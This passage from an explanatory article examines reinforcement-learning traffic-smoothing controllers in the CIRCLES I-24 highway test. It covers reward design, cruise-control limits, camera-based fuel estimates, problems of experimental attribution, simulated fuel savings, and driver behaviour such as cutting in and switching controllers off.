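where c₁ to c₄ are fixed weights. The third penalty averages over several cars and makes the reward partly system-wide. In a related controller, described below, the average covers the learning car and the 24 drivers behind it.

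Average speed would make a poor reward here. No one can overtake the recorded car, so its speed almost completely determines the average speed of the whole line. A learner could raise the average a little by following the recorded car closely, but that is the opposite of absorbing its waves. Fuel use does depend on how the learner drives, because braking and accelerating waste fuel even when the average speed stays the same.

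The reward also favors steady driving close to a given speed, so much of the smoothing was specified by the designers and did not emerge as it did in the ring experiments. The policy learned in training how to achieve it through a commercial cruise control.

The policy can change only the two adaptive cruise control settings that a driver normally chooses, which are the speed to hold on an open road and the time gap to keep behind a slower car. A small computer in the car changes them by imitating presses of the steering-wheel buttons. A press changes the speed setting by 1 mph, holding the button changes it by 5 mph, and another button cycles through time gaps of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. According to Nice and colleagues, the added equipment cost less than 3 per cent of the car's retail price.

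This arrangement provides most of the safety layer because the manufacturer's system still brakes for slower cars and handles cars that cut in, so a high speed setting from the policy cannot make the car drive into anything. The team also limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's speed over the last second, and kept it between 20 and 73 mph at all times.

The speed setting is only a maximum, so it no longer holds the car back when traffic moves below the setting's lower limit of 20 mph (8.9 m/s). The car then follows its leader much as an ordinary cruise control would, and the policy can only lengthen or shorten the time gap. Cars on both the *Flow* ring and the Arizona track averaged less than 20 mph, so the highway controller could not have used its speed setting to smooth traffic on either ring.

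Before the test, the team simulated stop-and-go traffic, a bottleneck and free flow to compare two versions of the server's planner and twelve car controllers (one simple hand-written rule, six versions of a more elaborate rule and five learned policies). They scored fuel economy, the number of cars getting through and average speed, and chose a learned policy with the planner that includes the learned slow-down zone.

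### What the cameras recorded

The test's main instrument was I-24 MOTION, a four-mile section of the highway where 276 cameras on tall poles track every vehicle. Lee and colleagues divided the section into cells of 200 m by 10 seconds. For each cell, they divided the total fuel used by the total distance driven to map fuel use over place and time.

The team estimated fuel use from each vehicle's speed and acceleration and the slope of the road, using formulas rather than direct measurement. On flat roads, the formulas agree to within 4 per cent with the detailed vehicle simulations from which the team derived them. The consortium's general goal was to improve energy efficiency by at least 10 per cent. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), which tests the formulas on real cars, stresses that the energy results depend heavily on the formulas' accuracy.

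Lee and colleagues published maps for two mornings. Drivers had the controller on 38 per cent of the time on Wednesday 16 November and 78 per cent of the time on Thursday. If test cars made up the same share of traffic as on Friday, cars with the controller on made up about 1.0 to 1.4 per cent of the traffic in the three lanes on Wednesday and 2.1 to 2.8 per cent on Thursday.

Waves crossed the section on both days, as the team had expected with so few controlled cars. Two events on the Wednesday suggest that the cars helped:

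- Around 7:00, a wave weakened as two test cars with the controller on drove through it. It grew while four cars with the controller off passed through, and weakened again when it met several with the controller on.
- Around 8:25, fuel use was high over about 1.5 km of road, where every test car had its controller off. On Thursday there was no such cluster of inactive cars and no similarly large patch of high fuel use.

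The second event is weak evidence. The patch lies between 5.0 and 6.5 km along the section, and the road climbs between 5 and 6 km, where Lee and colleagues find higher fuel use anyway. The hill was there on Thursday too, but a denser queue on it would raise fuel use with or without active test cars.

The first event is harder to attribute to other causes, because the same wave weakened, grew and weakened again in step with the controllers. But waves also grow and fade as drivers change lanes or leave at exits, and this is one wave from several mornings of traffic. Lee and colleagues describe it as an anecdote. They write that the cars "may still have had some positive contribution" to efficiency, but do not quantify the overall saving. Nice and colleagues, who report on the equipment, say they do not evaluate how well the control algorithms worked.

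### Separating the effect from an ordinary morning

On the Arizona ring, Stern and colleagues could switch the control on and off while the same drivers stayed on the same track. Thousands of different people drove past each hour on I-24, and traffic volume, weather, lorries and minor accidents varied from day to day.

Suppose fuel use per kilometre normally varies by about 10 per cent from one morning to the next. If researchers compared five test mornings with five ordinary ones, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 6 per cent. A real saving of 5 per cent would be too small to detect reliably, and even a 10 per cent saving, the consortium's goal, would be hard to confirm.

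Nice and colleagues report that the team kept revising its software overnight and ran six versions on 50 or more cars, so the five mornings were also not repeats of one experiment. The test cars added about 160 vehicles an hour to an already congested road, which could have made traffic slightly worse before any controller improved it.

Comparing places where the controllers were on with places where they were off avoids some of these problems but creates another, because drivers decided when to switch them off. For example, they switched them off before leaving the highway, and traffic often behaves differently near exits. If they also did so when traffic became unpleasant, cars with inactive controllers would be in the worst jams without having caused them.

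A stronger design would switch all the controllers on and off together at random times, with each period long enough for the traffic to respond. A wave takes about 19 to 26 minutes to travel back through four miles, so a two-hour rush could hold about four half-hour periods, and a week about twenty. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* describes an agent-based traffic simulation that the consortium used for evaluation, which models each traveller or vehicle separately. A simulation can estimate the same morning's traffic without test cars, but the result depends on how well it models the drivers.

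### Fuel savings from simulation

The large fuel savings associated with this project come from simulation. In one study that Lee and colleagues summarise, a single AV cut fuel use by up to 10 per cent, and eight AVs in a longer line cut it by 24 per cent. The study calculated each AV's movements using complete information about how the lead car was going to drive. No real car has that information, so these figures are benchmarks for other controllers.

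*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) reports savings for a learned policy. Like the policy in the Rogues, this one trained behind recorded I-24 drives, but it sets the car's acceleration directly and observes the speed of the car ahead and the gap to it. It also receives target speeds for its own position and for points 200 m, 500 m and 1 km ahead.

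They tested it on six drives that it had not trained on, with 200 vehicles behind the recorded car. The table gives the gain in miles per gallon for the whole line, compared with a line of only IDM drivers. Drive 1 is mostly free-flowing, and drive 6 has many stop-and-go waves.

| Drive | 4% AVs | 4% AVs, with lane changes | 10% AVs | 10% AVs, with lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
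| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 15.4% | 29.0% | 18.6% |

Lichtlé and colleagues describe the 15.4 per cent gain in miles per gallon on drive 6 as a reduction of over 15 per cent in energy consumption, but that gain is equivalent to a 13.3 per cent reduction in fuel per mile.

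As expected, the gains are largest where there are the most waves to remove. But the simulated 4 per cent share of AVs is higher than the share in the highway test once the inactive cars are left out. The simulated AVs were also evenly spaced and never switched off, and the drivers behind them followed the same kind of formula as in training.

Without the target speed, the gain on drive 6 with 4 per cent AVs and no lane changes fell from 20.0 to 16.9 per cent, so most of the benefit came from how the car responded to the vehicle ahead.

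On drive 6, with 4 per cent AVs and lane changes, smoothing also cut the number of cars that got through by about 5 per cent. Lichtlé and colleagues found that a larger maximum gap saves more fuel but usually lets fewer cars pass.

### Drivers in the gap, behind it and at the wheel

The best-studied human reaction to a smoothing car is cutting in front of it. In the lane-changing tests above, Lichtlé and colleagues used a model fitted to data from I-24. At every step, the model gives the probability that a car cuts in front of each vehicle, based on the size of the gap and the speed of the car ahead. A car that leaves a longer gap can therefore have more cars cut in. The random lane changes on the rings of Kreidieh and colleagues did not include this effect.

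Cutting in reduced the gain on drive 5 with 4 per cent AVs from 17.1 to 8.4 per cent. But it raised the gain on drives 1 and 2, perhaps because cars that cut in also disturb human drivers, which gives the AVs more to smooth. It also let more cars through, since drivers filled the gaps that the AVs need to smooth traffic, and this recovered some of the capacity lost to those gaps.

The model has only one lane, so cars that cut in appear without leaving another lane. In real traffic, each one leaves a gap in the lane it came from, and the drivers there react to it. In the University of Western Australia's simulations with a second lane, longer gaps led to more cutting in and new waves, which is a reason not to dismiss this effect.

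When another vehicle cuts in ahead, the measured gap suddenly shrinks, and a controller that reacts to the gap may brake hard and start a new wave. For the versions that set acceleration directly, Lee and colleagues added a rule that detects this jump, checks that the situation is safe, and eases the car into its new acceleration. In one recorded case, a car cut in 65 m ahead. The rule was active for 2.9 seconds and removed most of the sudden braking. The Rogues relied on their own cruise control to handle cut-ins.

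Impatience among drivers behind the car is much harder to study in simulation. The IDM has no memory, so its drivers cannot grow impatient, and the cut-in model does not track how long anyone has waited. *Virtual Rings on Highways* presents the expectation that drivers would be less likely to overtake a car that also responds to the traffic behind it, but leaves lane changes to future work. The CIRCLES team planned for impatience by limiting how far below current traffic speed a car could set its cruise control, partly to keep the car's behaviour socially acceptable, and by penalising overly long gaps in the reward.

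The test drivers also had to accept the smoothing. Although they were trained for the job, they had the controller off most of the time on Wednesday. Use rose to 78 per cent of the time on Thursday. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise partly to drivers growing more comfortable with the system and partly to more reliable traffic information, but the figures do not separate the two effects. Private owners would have less reason to persist with a car that slows down before they can see why.

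At the time of the test, Seibold said in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) that such cars would make journeys steadier and save fuel for everyone on the road, but would not eliminate congestion. Drivers who believe this may be more willing to stay behind a smoothing car than those who see only the empty road ahead of it. A driving simulator can test both groups in the same traffic.
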